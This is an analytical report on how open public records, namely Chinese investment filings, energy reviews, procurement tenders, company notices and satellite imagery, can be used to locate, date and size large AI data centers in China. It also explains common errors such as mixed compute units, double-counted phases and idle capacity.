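# Open-source methods for locating large AI data centers inside China

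## What has to be found and what records a Chinese data center leaves

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of chips specialized for training and running AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates for the world's largest sites, counts buildings as one data center when they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 km), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run AI hardware. China has a growing number of these data centers, but official figures on them are mostly totals for the country or a region. For example, People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) puts the computing capacity of Inner Mongolia at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, and nobody can identify a particular building from that total. A small number of researchers outside China therefore try to list the data centers site by site, using public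 material such as government notices, tenders, company reports and satellite photographs.

"Where is it?" turns out to be six questions:

1. Does the site exist, or only a plan for it?
2. Where exactly is it?
3. Does it hold AI chips, or ordinary servers?
4. Is it running?
5. How large is it?
6. Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

Good evidence on one of these can be useless for the others. In September 2026 TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. The report is fairly detailed about the chips, size and user. But The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* pointed out that the timing and scale were still plans, and that the information came from people familiar with the project rather than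 from DeepSeek. The location was given only as Ulanqab, a prefecture-level city larger than Switzerland.

China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026), published a month earlier, has the opposite strengths. It reports that Envision Group had completed construction of what the company calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility. This establishes that the building exists, but other evidence is needed to show that anyone has filled it with chips and switched them on.

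Even when a campus's location is known precisely, some of its buildings may hold no AI chips or may not be operating. Huawei has a campus in Horinger, near the Inner Mongolian capital Hohhot, with nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, bought high-resolution satellite images and saw far fewer cooling towers in the north zone than in the other two. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average and so need more cooling. They concluded that the north zone probably holds no powerful AI chips and left it out of their analysis. Of the four AI buildings that remained, one looked finished but showed no sign of operation.

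### Power, chips and firms

Researchers measure a data center's size by its power or its computing performance. *IT power* is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone, in megawatts (MW). *Facility power* is IT power plus the power needed for cooling, power conversion and lighting. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. Without better evidence, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The average PUE over a year is slightly lower because cooling needs the most power on hot days.

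Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the operating part of that campus at 170 MW of IT power, or 204 to 238 MW of facility power at those ratios. These figures are capacities, and actual consumption averages 60–80% of capacity at the sites Epoch AI covers, so converting a site's annual electricity use directly into megawatts underestimates its capacity.

The usual unit of performance is the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's computing performance. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the theoretical peak in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's peak of 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second. Cottier and Bye estimate that a Huawei Ascend 910C equals about 0.76 H100e and that the chips running at Horinger total about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions that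 counting operations is not enough, because memory and the links between chips also limit what a cluster can do.

Chinese announcements usually give computing capacity in PFLOPS or EFLOPS, which are 10^15 and 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. These units are less reliable in practice than H100e, although they look more exact, because a chip's speed depends on how many bits each number has. On many AI chips, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak rate. A developer's post, *DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's Ascend 950*, lists the chip at 1 PFLOPS in an 8-bit format (FP8) and 2 PFLOPS in a 4-bit one (FP4). The post is a weak source, but Epoch AI's projection for a future Horinger building implies nearly the same 8-bit figure.

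Sparsity can add another factor of two. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a regular pattern, and the manufacturer then quotes a rate that counts the skipped operations. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3.958 PFLOPS in FP8 with sparsity. Epoch AI halves this figure because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity.

People's Daily Online puts Inner Mongolia's computing total at 363,000 petaflops but doesn't state the number format. The total equals about 183,000 H100s if it is in FP8 without sparsity, or about 92,000 if it is in FP8 with sparsity. If it is in FP16, it equals about 367,000, because the H100 performs half as many operations per second in FP16 as in FP8 without sparsity. FP16 seems most likely. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) uses that format for the national total of 788 EFLOPS in June 2025. Epoch AI's central estimates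 for just two campuses in the region, Horinger and the one in its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), also add up to 204,000 H100e, which is more than either FP8 figure.

Official figures that look comparable can also use different number formats. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target for 2025 of 300 EFLOPS in FP32, a 32-bit format. Comparing 788 with 300 would suggest that China had far exceeded its target, but the comparison is meaningless until someone converts one figure to the other's format, chip by chip.

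Ownership needs definitions too, because three firms may share one building. The *operator* runs the building, the *chip owner* owns the chips, and the *user* runs its work on them. VNET, a data center company, operates the Bayin campus in Ulanqab. Epoch AI lists ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, as both chip owner and user there, but labels both entries "speculative".

### The paper trail of a Chinese project

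A large project passes through a series of offices before anyone installs a server, and most of them produce a record.

| Stage | Who issues the record | Normally public? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing ceremony | Local government and the company | Yes, as news |
| Investment filing | Development and reform bureau, often at county level | In part, through an online platform |
| Land grant | Local natural-resources bureau | Usually the result |
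| Energy-conservation review | Provincial-level review authority for large projects | Often the decision, seldom the energy report |
| Environmental assessment | City or county ecology bureau | Yes, but many projects need none |
| Grid connection | The grid company | No |
| Tenders and award notices | The buyer or its agent | Usually for public buyers; private firms choose |
| Construction permit | Local housing and construction bureau | Often |
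| Completion acceptance | The developer files with the construction authority | Sometimes |

This order is typical but not fixed. Satellite images of the VNET campus, for example, show land clearing in late March 2024, the same month the company announced its signing ceremony with the Ulanqab government.

The investment filing is the first record with legal weight. The State Council's *企业投资项目核准和备案管理条例* (2016), the regulation on company investment projects, requires formal approval for projects that touch national security, strategic resources or major public interests, and only a filing with the local authority for the rest. Guangdong Development and Reform Commission's *广东省发展改革委关于企业投资项目核准和备案管理的实施细则（试行）*, the province's rules for applying that regulation, assigns most filings to county-level bureaus, so a search of provincial websites alone is likely to miss many. A filing shows only an intent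 to build. Seetao's *In 2026, the total investment in eleven major projects exceeded 4 billion* (2026), an article on a trade site, therefore describes plans when it counts eleven newly filed data center and computing projects worth about 4.06 billion yuan.

Filings and approvals go through a national online platform, which gives each project a code that every agency must use. The code may be the most useful item in the file for a researcher, because it links documents from different agencies. *固定资产投资项目代码管理规范*, the rules for these codes, sets the first four digits as the year and month of registration and the next six as the district. *企业投资项目事中事后监管办法*, the measures on supervising company projects, also requires the authorities to check that firms report the start, progress and completion of construction on the platform, at least for projects that need approval. Outsiders may not be able to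 see all of this, because the platform has a public portal and a separate system on the government's own network. Projects that involve state secrets are not on the platform.

A land grant is much better evidence of location than a ceremony because it ties a named company to a particular plot. Seetao's *Qingyang Western Intelligent Computing Center begins construction phase* (2026), for example, reports that Zhichuang Blueprint Digital Technology obtained the right to use land in Qingyang, Gansu province, on 8 May 2026.

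The energy-conservation review is the strictest control on a project. UNEP's *Decree of the National Development and Reform Commission* summarizes the national measures, which make passing the review a condition for construction, completion and operation. In Inner Mongolia, the regional Development and Reform Commission's *内蒙古自治区固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025) sends any project that uses the energy of 10,000 tons of coal or more a year to the region's own review authority. That is about 81 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, or a steady draw of a little over 9 MW, so every large AI data center is far above the threshold. In certain sectors, projects that use the energy of 500,000 tons or more a year go to the national commission in Beijing.

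Approval lapses if construction has not begun within two years, and a further inspection is required before operation. The rules call for letting people look up the process and result, but they do not require publishing the energy report itself, which contains the detailed numbers. They also exempt secret projects from review.

Environmental assessments are a patchier record, because the national catalogue of project types that need one has no entry for data centers as such. Shaanxi Department of Ecology and Environment's *陕西省生态环境厅关于发布《陕西省生态环境厅审批环境影响评价文件的建设项目目录（2024 年本）》的通知* (2024), a notice dividing approvals between levels of government, confirms that projects outside the catalogue are not part of the assessment system. The catalogue's 2021 edition appears to remain in use, since Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Ecology and Environment amended and reissued its city rules, *《建设项目环境影响评价分类管理名录》上海市实施细化规定（2021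 年版）* (2021), in 2026.

A data center's supporting facilities, especially its substation, often need an environmental impact assessment. These assessments partly make up for missing information about the grid connection, since grid companies do not normally publish their agreements with customers. In Datong, Shanxi province, 山西中云智谷数据科技有限责任公司's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2026) assesses a substation at a data center park. The public version names the builder but leaves the coordinates blank. The project code begins 2412-140200, which dates the registration to December 2024, nineteen months before the assessment. The Datong Ecology and Environment Bureau (2026) posts its intended decisions on such forms for five working days, with each project's location, builder and a short description.

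Official rules give less assurance that a data center will leave tender records. *绿色数据中心政府采购需求标准（试行）* (2023), a trial standard for buying data center equipment and services, covers state bodies, public institutions and associations that spend public funds. It does not cover a private company that equips its own building with its own money.

Completion acceptance, the official filing that a building is finished and inspected, comes last. A local government announced one for Building 2 at Horinger around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI took the filing to mean that the structure was complete, added three months for installing the servers, and estimated that the building would start operating on 22 December.

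### The American comparison

In the United States, one document, the air permit, can answer several of the six questions. Data centers normally need one because their backup diesel generators pollute the air, and many local governments post the permits online. According to Epoch AI, the permit gives at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application often adds blueprints, the planned number of buildings, the address and the owner. Researchers can also use permits to check their other methods. For a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity from the cooling towers visible from above, and the water flow stated in a permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

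China has no close counterpart to the American air permit for backup generators. Beijing Municipal Ecology and Environment Bureau's *北京市生态环境局关于发布《〈建设项目环境影响评价分类管理名录〉北京市实施细化规定（2021 年本）》的公告* (2021), a consultation draft of the city's assessment rules, expressly excludes standby diesel generation from the power-plant category, so these generators would not trigger an assessment under that heading. American permits are an imperfect guide too, because local governments differ in what they publish and some of the largest sites have far less backup capacity than their peak load. The Chinese energy report must state planned annual energy consumption, which would be an excellent guide to size if researchers could regularly obtain it.

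### Where to look, and how the search goes wrong

National policy narrows the search. Under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Compute, the government steers energy-hungry computing towards designated districts in regions with cheaper electricity. Walmsley, in *"Experts" wrong again*, counts eight national hubs containing ten clusters. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes the main destinations, which include Horinger and Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, Zhangjiakou near Beijing, Gui'an in Guizhou, Qingyang in Gansu and Zhongwei in Ningxia. A researcher with a vague report of a site "in Gansu" would therefore look first in Qingyang. But the clusters don't contain every important site. Datong is on no official list of clusters, yet it has a massive data center run by the company Chindata. According to Tao, the most advanced AI facilities are concentrated in the big, rich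 cities, and many western sites still do general-purpose computing and storage.

Four kinds of error recur in this work. The first is *a site that is not there*, which includes an announced project that nobody built and a real data center without AI chips. Sinocities found that announced investment in the hubs had reached almost 75% of the planned 400 billion yuan, although some of those projects had not broken ground. The second, *a site missed*, is the opposite error and much harder to notice. Globaia's *The Build-out* used a version of Epoch AI's data in which only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, and Globaia attributes this to what open sources can verify.

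*A wrong date* usually comes from an assumption about how long it takes to get servers working once the shell is finished, like the three months at Horinger. If the chips arrive late, the estimate is off by the length of the delay. Even a perfect analysis of the building can leave *a wrong owner or user* undetected, since cooling towers look the same whoever rents the chips. Errors of size are a matter of degree, so a range like the one for Horinger expresses them better than calling the estimate right or wrong.

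## Local government announcements and project approvals

A Chinese data center often first becomes public in a local news item about a signing ceremony or the start of construction. Local governments publish many of these items because their officials gain from them. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a commentary on China's computing centers, attributes this to the way officials are assessed. The national goal is self-sufficiency in computing, which no single city can demonstrate, so cities report what they can count: money invested, racks installed and petaflops built. Companies that use the computing look instead at measures such as how many racks are occupied and what it costs to run a model. A city can therefore report many installed racks even if few are occupied.

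Cities also compete. 赛格大道 cites a count in which 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities name AI in their plans for 2026–2030. Even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, once planned a 1.5 billion yuan computing center.

Energy policy gives local governments in the west another reason to build. Ma (2026) argues in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that Beijing wants data centers there to use up surplus wind and solar power. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, among the regions that waste the most renewable power. Cities then advertise for tenants. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* quotes a promotional release from Hohhot that offers electricity at about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour and more than 200 days a year when outdoor air can be used for cooling.

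As a result, local notices are plentiful, and when they are wrong, they tend to overstate the number and size of data centers.

### What a notice contains

Notices typically name the company and the district and give some measure of size, though the measure varies. *和林格尔新区四个智算项目集中开工 总投资152亿元* (高, 2026) reports that construction has started on four projects in Horinger New Area, near Hohhot. Inner Mongolia Daily's *算力项目建设加速推进* (2026) is little more than a photo caption for another building site there. 金融界's *全球运营商最大单体智算中心扩容工程在内蒙古竣工，投运后总算力20100P* (2026) reports that China Mobile, a state telecom company, has completed an expansion, and China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) covers Envision's campus in Ulanqab.

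| Source | Project | Stage | Money | Area | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 高 | Four projects, Horinger | Construction started | 15.2 billion yuan in all | 630,000 m² of floor in all | Not given |
| Inner Mongolia Daily | Dongfang Guoxin, Horinger | First building topped out | Not given | Not given | 20,000 racks |
| 金融界 | China Mobile, Horinger | Expansion completed | 2.7 billion yuan | 44,500 m² of floor | 120 MW of IT power; 20,100 petaflops |
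| China Daily | Envision, Ulanqab | Building completed | Not disclosed | 120,000 m² | Designed for 1 million petaflops and up to 1 million AI chips |

The 120 MW figure is the most useful number in the table because few notices state power. However, 金融界's page carries a disclaimer that AI wrote it from third-party data, so the figure needs to be confirmed elsewhere. China Daily's *Volcano Engine computing power center launches in Hohhot* also states power, giving 100 MW of rack power for a center of ByteDance's cloud business.

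The number of racks is a poor guide to whether a data center is for AI. Dongfang Guoxin's 20,000 racks would make a very large data center, but its stated purpose is to store and back up data from industrial companies, which ordinary servers can do. Envision's figures are for what its building could hold. The Next Web points out that the company has not disclosed the chips, the buyers of the computing, or the share of the campus that draws power today.

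### From the notice to the plot

None of the four notices gives a street address, and the quickest way to find one is often through the company behind the project. Sinnet, a listed data center company, is behind one of the four projects that 高 reported, and a month earlier it had published *关于对和林格尔智算中心项目追加投资的可行性报告* (2026), a feasibility report on investing more in the project. The report names the local subsidiary that will carry out the project, gives the plot's area as about 71,500 square meters, and lists the road on each of the four sides. Two of these roads were still under construction, so an ordinary map may not show them, but a recent satellite image probably would.

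The four projects together cover about 706 mu (47 hectares), and the document also shows that Sinnet's plot is only about 15% of that. The notice gives only the totals, so it can't be used to work out Sinnet's share.

The subsidiary's name is the next thing to search for, because land grants and permits usually carry the local company's name. If one of these documents has the project code, searching for that code leads to the others.

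Permits can also supply the address when the company publishes nothing. The Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *建设工程规划许可证* (2026), a construction planning permit from Shanghai, names a China Mobile subsidiary as the builder and gives the street address and floor area. The permit covers a 3,996-square-meter equipment platform for China Mobile's Lingang data center, so an analyst who found it by searching for "data center" would be wrong to count it as a new data center.

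Similarly, when Epoch AI can't find a site in published satellite images, it uses AI tools to search for documents, and this often turns up a more precise address.

### What the lists and totals count

The most systematic public list with a stated method is Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by an American intelligence company and a policy organization. They looked for sites that met four conditions:

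- Chinese-language sources call the site an "intelligent computing center" or a "supercomputing center".
- Authoritative Chinese sources describe its use as deep learning, machine learning or services driven by advanced algorithms.
- A Chinese organization owns it.
- Its public announcement came before March 2025.

They found 207 sites, 106 of them operational and 101 only announced. Two of the 207 are outside China, in Indonesia and the Philippines.

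The 106 operational sites are at least partly running, but their computing total is misleading. Strider and SCSP count a site as operational once any phase is running, and credit it with the computing power of every planned phase. Their total of 350,000 petaflops for operational sites therefore includes computing power from buildings that don't exist yet. They acknowledge that many sites on the list will need five to ten years to reach full capacity. They also couldn't establish the number format for most sites, so the total mixes formats. It is also unclear how many sites the whole list's total covers, since they give the number as 184 in one place and 170 in another, and their two subtotals add up to 168.

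The list is also incomplete. Strider and SCSP cite an analyst at a government-affiliated research center who counted more than 250 AI data centers finished or under construction by mid-2024. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the official total for AI computing at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops. Strider and SCSP's figure for all their sites at full planned size is less than half that. Different number formats and construction since March 2025 may explain part of the gap.

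Regional totals are harder to interpret. According to Caixin Global's AI-generated digest of its own reporting, Ulanqab had "attracted" 84 data center projects worth over 500 billion yuan by the end of 2025. "Attracted" presumably means signed. Some of the projects are certainly operating, but the total doesn't separate them from the rest.

Other evidence shows that much of Ulanqab's construction is real. Chen reports in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* that a visitor can spot more than 30 data centers on a ten-minute drive through one of the city's industrial zones. Caixin Global's digest also cites a local statistics bureau figure that internet data services in the city used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026. That is an average draw of about 920 MW.

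赛格大道 gives a much higher figure for Ulanqab, 12.5 GW in June 2026, and describes it as more than a tenfold expansion from 1.2 GW in 2025. However, only the 12.5 GW figure includes planned capacity, so the comparison is almost useless for measuring growth.

In August 2026, companies signed 12 projects worth 186.46 billion yuan at a conference in Hohhot. *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026) describes the event, which also featured new industry reports and platforms for trading AI services. The total covers only signed projects and is not limited to data centers. The Next Web's account also includes factories for computing and electrical equipment.

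Official counts of existing data centers can use different units from one report to the next. In June 2026, Xinhua's *呼和浩特绿色算力产业发展观察* (2026) reported 66 companies and institutions with data centers in Hohhot. The Next Web reported 62 computing centers in Horinger New Area alone in August, and People's Daily's *呼和浩特深耕绿色算力新赛道* (2026) reported 98 large data center projects in Hohhot in December. Because these are counts of organizations, centers and projects, they can't show how fast the number of sites is growing. Computing capacity in use is a better measure of growth, and it rose from 125,000 petaflops in Xinhua's report to 211,000 in People's Daily's.

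BloombergNEF, an energy research company, counts operating capacity separately from planned capacity. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* carries Bloomberg's account of the analysis, which BloombergNEF published on 8 September 2026. More than half of China's data center pipeline is in the north and northwest, although the region has much less in operation than the established centers. It could have a third of the country's operating capacity by 2030. The pipeline covers sites that are not yet running, but Bloomberg's account doesn't separate those under construction from those only planned.

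*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) uses a database of over 1,000 facilities to separate built capacity from planned capacity. It estimates that China has built more than 24 GW, that about 20 GW more has a delivery date, and that a further 30 GW has only been announced. Counting every announced project as built would give about three times the capacity that exists. Like BloombergNEF's figures, these estimates cover all data centers, not only those for AI.

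### When a milestone is announced

Notices are most useful when they cover a single legal step for a single building. For example, Epoch AI used a completion filing to estimate the start date of Building 2 at Huawei's Horinger campus. Satellite images supported the filing, since the building looked structurally complete on 7 June 2026 and had little construction activity around it by 18 August. The main remaining uncertainty was how long Huawei would need to install the servers. The estimated date, 22 December, is still a few weeks away, so the estimate is untested.

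Building 6 on the same campus has no such filing, so Epoch AI estimated its date from how long other buildings took, about two years at Horinger and 550 days for a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus. The estimate is February 2028, which could easily be off by several months.

News reports of a "start" are much less precise. China Daily published *Huawei Cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* in October 2023, when land clearing on the campus had just begun. Epoch AI estimates that the first building began operating in June 2025, twenty months later.

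Companies also announce milestones that they have not reached. A well-documented case from the United Arab Emirates shows how far a company's statements can differ from satellite images, though it can't show how often this happens in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares Khazna's statements with satellite images of a 100 MW data center it is building in Ajman.

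Khazna was right when it announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. An image from the day before shows disturbed soil inside a marked perimeter. In a press release reproduced in Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW*, Khazna also promised to finish in 15 months and to be operational by the third quarter of 2025. These promises are hard to reconcile, because 15 months from the announcement would be January 2026.

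On 21 April 2025 Khazna stated that the steel structures were complete, and Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi* repeated the claim. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion around August, when part of the eastern end still had none. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The April statement also gave a new date of December 2026 for the initial phase alone, fifteen months after the end of the quarter in which the whole data center was supposed to be operating.

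### Projects that stall and phases that count twice

Some signed projects are never built. A Reuters story carried by Malay Mail (2025) reported more than 100 data center project cancellations in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Other projects stop partway through. 赛格大道 describes a computing center in Guangzhou where all work stopped in early 2026 because the money had run out and shareholders had not paid in their capital. No public event marks the end of a project, so a list compiled from notices will still include cancelled and stalled projects until somebody checks them again.

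Beijing has since made it harder to start a data center project. According to Reuters, the national planning commission tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March 2025 and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that a project must have an agreement to sell its computing power and reach a minimum utilization. BloombergNEF reports that large projects now need national approval before construction. This approval is much better evidence than a signing ceremony because it comes from officials outside the city who had a reason to refuse.

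Phased construction also creates a risk that a hasty reader could easily record planned capacity as already running. China Daily (2025) reported that the first phase of a computing cluster in Zhengzhou had become operational and, in the next sentence, that the whole center would exceed 100,000 petaflops once complete.

Reports on China Mobile's Hohhot center show how the same phase of a project can be counted twice. In June 2026, Xinhua reported about 20,000 AI chips and 6,700 petaflops. In December, People's Daily reported about the same number of chips but more than 20,000 petaflops. The same chips would not have tripled in speed in six months, so the December report most likely combines the old chip count with the total capacity after the expansion, which 金融界 gives as 20,100 petaflops, including 16,700 for AI. The 16,700 looks like the original 6,700 plus 10,000 new petaflops. If so, adding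 the June figure of 6,700 to the October figure of 16,700 would give 23,400 petaflops for AI, which is 40% too high.

Investment figures may cover very different things. China Mobile's 2.7 billion yuan (about $400 million) is the value of a building contract. Epoch AI estimates that the operating part of Huawei's Horinger campus cost $6.4 billion for 170 MW, and at that rate China Mobile's 120 MW would cost about $4.5 billion. The contract almost certainly excludes the chips, which are most of the cost.

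The total a company announces for a plan that will take many years can be much larger than the current capacity of a campus in that plan. VNET's Bayin campus in Ulanqab is part of a 10 GW project. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has 221 MW of IT power today and will have 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027.

### Finished but idle

A data center can be complete and full of chips but barely used. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review published an investigation based on interviews with contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarizes its main finding, that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. That figure came from Chinese news outlets. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* draws on the same investigation, so it does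 not independently confirm the finding.

Other figures also suggest low utilization, though. Four people told Reuters in July 2025 that utilization was around 20–30%. 赛格大道 cites a calculation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, that customers used 1.4 billion of the roughly 3.8 billion chip-hours that AI centers could have supplied in 2025, or 36.8%. An institute belonging to the server maker Inspur estimates about 30%.

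Demand has since risen sharply. Official figures in The Next Web's article put China's daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, at about 100 billion in early 2024 and 140 trillion in March 2026. This growth has only partly filled the idle centers. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports a shortage of advanced computing while less powerful capacity sits underused because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. Everlyn and colleagues also find high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity.

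Part of the confusion comes from the word "utilization". At a conference in Shanghai in November 2026, which Yicai's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* covers, the data center manager Zheng Zheng distinguished three rates:

- the share of chips installed in racks
- the share allocated to a customer
- the share steadily doing productive work

A center can score well on the first two and badly on the third. A figure of 30% is therefore ambiguous for someone trying to tell whether a site is running. It could mean that most of the racks are empty or that all the chips are switched on and waiting for work, and these two cases would look quite different from outside.

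A local government could truthfully announce a data center as complete whether its servers are busy or mostly unused. The customer's name may be a better clue to how much of it is in use than any national average. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2026 that almost no chips in the company's cloud servers were idle. 赛格大道 contrasts this with a computing park in western China, where a new hall for 100,000 Chinese-made chips had less than 20% of its racks in use.

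## Procurement tenders

Local announcements rarely name the chips a data center will use, but a tender (a published request for bids) usually describes the hardware in detail, because suppliers can't quote a price without knowing what the buyer wants. An award notice later names the winner and the price. These documents are among the best public evidence of what Chinese organizations try to buy, but much weaker evidence of where the equipment ends up.

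### Who has to publish

Two laws require most of the tenders. The Government Procurement Law covers government bodies, public institutions such as state universities, and other organizations that spend public money. The Tendering and Bidding Law covers certain construction projects, including many funded by state-owned firms, and the important equipment for them.

State telecom operators use tenders even when they only want servers for an existing building, although such purchases by state firms may fall outside both laws. The winning bids in China Telecom's central server purchase for 2024–2025 totaled about 17.7 billion yuan, according to Star Market Daily, and the winners included Lenovo, ZTE and Inspur. According to a broker's note reported by Zhitong Financial, an earlier round included 4,175 AI training servers, compared with 1,268 GPU servers in the round before it. China Telecom split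 the 2024–2025 purchase into packages by server type rather than destination, so an analyst can learn from it that the company buys AI servers in bulk, but not which buildings they go to.

Private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can buy from any supplier without disclosing it, as can Huawei and VNET, which run the two large Inner Mongolian campuses described earlier. A map based only on tenders would therefore show many universities, county investment companies and telecom operators, but few of the companies that train China's leading models. It would also have gaps because some tender sites don't load outside China.

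### One tender, field by field

Guangxi Government Procurement Center's *中医药人工智能研究中心计算服务器采购* (2026) shows what a tender contains. It is the preview version of a tender for a small purchase of servers for an AI research center at Guangxi University of Chinese Medicine, in the southern city of Nanning.

| Field | Entry | What an analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Project number | GXZC2026-G1-000578-CGZX | What to search for to find corrections and the award notice |
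| Buyer | The university, with its street address | Who pays |
| Delivery place | In Nanning, at a place the buyer chooses | The city only |
| Main item | One server with at least 8 GPUs | Quantity |
| Each GPU | At least 141 GB of memory and 1,979 TFLOPS in FP16 | The model, indirectly |
| Power supplies | At least six of 2.8–3 kW, two of them spare | The server needs at most about 12 kW |
| Price | Ceiling of 3.705 million yuan | An upper limit that also covers software, a switch and three smaller servers |
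| Delivery time | Working within 60 days of the contract | The earliest useful date to look for it |
| Bid deadline | Blank | Bidding has not opened |
| Winner | None yet | Needs the award notice |

The tender omits the GPU's name, but the memory and speed match Nvidia's data sheet for the H200, a chip the United States blocked from sale to China until December 2025. A Tsinghua University specification for six servers with at least four GPUs each, or at least 24 in total, also omits the model name. A search for only "A100" would miss it, but the required 80 GB of memory and 312 TFLOPS match that Nvidia chip.

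The two universities also use "FP16" differently. Nvidia's figure of 1,979 teraflops for the H200 assumes sparsity, while its figure of 312 teraflops for the A100 does not. Neither document mentions this, so an analyst who compared the figures directly would overstate the H200's advantage by a factor of two.

The tender's stated location, "in Nanning", is too broad to be much use, but minor clauses narrow it down. The winning bidder must remove installation waste from campus and adapt the racks' power supply, so the server is probably going into an existing room at the university rather than a new building. The bidder must also supply software licenses for at least two servers and 16 GPUs, twice what the university is buying, so the university probably already has a second server or expects to get one.

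Another clause bars imported products, which the tender defines as goods made outside China's customs territory that entered through customs. This seems to rule out supplying an H200, though a server assembled in China may count as domestic whatever chips it contains.

Under the tender, the university chooses from the evaluators' ranking, and the procurement center publishes an award notice within two working days. The winner then has 25 days to sign the contract and 60 more to get the server working, so the server should be running within 85 days of the award if nothing slips. The university pays 30% in advance and the rest only after the equipment passes inspection, so a record of that inspection, where one is public, is much better evidence of delivery than the award.

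A bid can be more specific than the tender it answers. Digital Guangxi Group's *开标一览表* (2026), a price table for an expansion of a cloud service in Guangxi, lists the maker, model, quantity and unit price of each item. It includes 68 ordinary Huawei switches of one model at 79,500 yuan each, but only two switches for connecting AI servers to one another, at 780,111 yuan each. The AI part of the expansion is therefore probably small. The table is an offer and does not show whether the bid won.

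### Thirty-nine projects in the western desert

The best-known attempt to find large AI data centers in China through tenders is Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, from July 2025. Bloomberg also analyzed investment approvals and company filings, and found plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts.

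RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024. By June 2025, at least seven were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that the plans would take more than 14,000 servers, which is consistent with 115,000 chips at the usual eight per server. Nyocor, an energy company from Tianjin, planned 625 of these servers in several phases, starting with 250.

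About 70% of the planned computing power was to go into one compound in Yiwu, a county in the Gobi Desert in eastern Xinjiang. Tom's Hardware reports that this compound would have around 80,500 chips. That is exactly 70% of 115,000, so the figure appears to have been calculated rather than taken from the documents. The calculation assumes that the compound's share of the chips equals its share of the computing power.

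Tom's Hardware calls the compound a single state-owned data center, but Bloomberg contacted eight data center operators in Yiwu. If several of them are in the compound, it would count as several data centers under Epoch AI's definition. RCR Wireless didn't have the compound's name and mentioned a possible match in Urumqi, several hundred kilometers away, where a state computing center was planned.

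Bloomberg's reporters also visited the outskirts of Yiwu and confirmed a data center construction site there, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. A large solar power tower already stood in the area. The operators ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled at short notice. The Xinjiang government and the industry ministry in Beijing didn't reply.

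The documents did not explain how the companies would get chips that nobody could legally sell them. Bloomberg reported finding no evidence that China had amassed the 115,000 chips or could do so. It also found no evidence that the smaller number of restricted chips thought to be in China had gone to centralized sites.

American officials were skeptical. Bloomberg spoke to people familiar with US investigations into chip exports, and none had known about the Xinjiang projects. They believed that some banned chips were in China but knew of no smuggling network that could deliver more than 100,000 to one place. *China’s ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul* reports that two senior Biden administration officials estimated that the whole country had around 25,000, which one of them thought "would not be terribly concerning".

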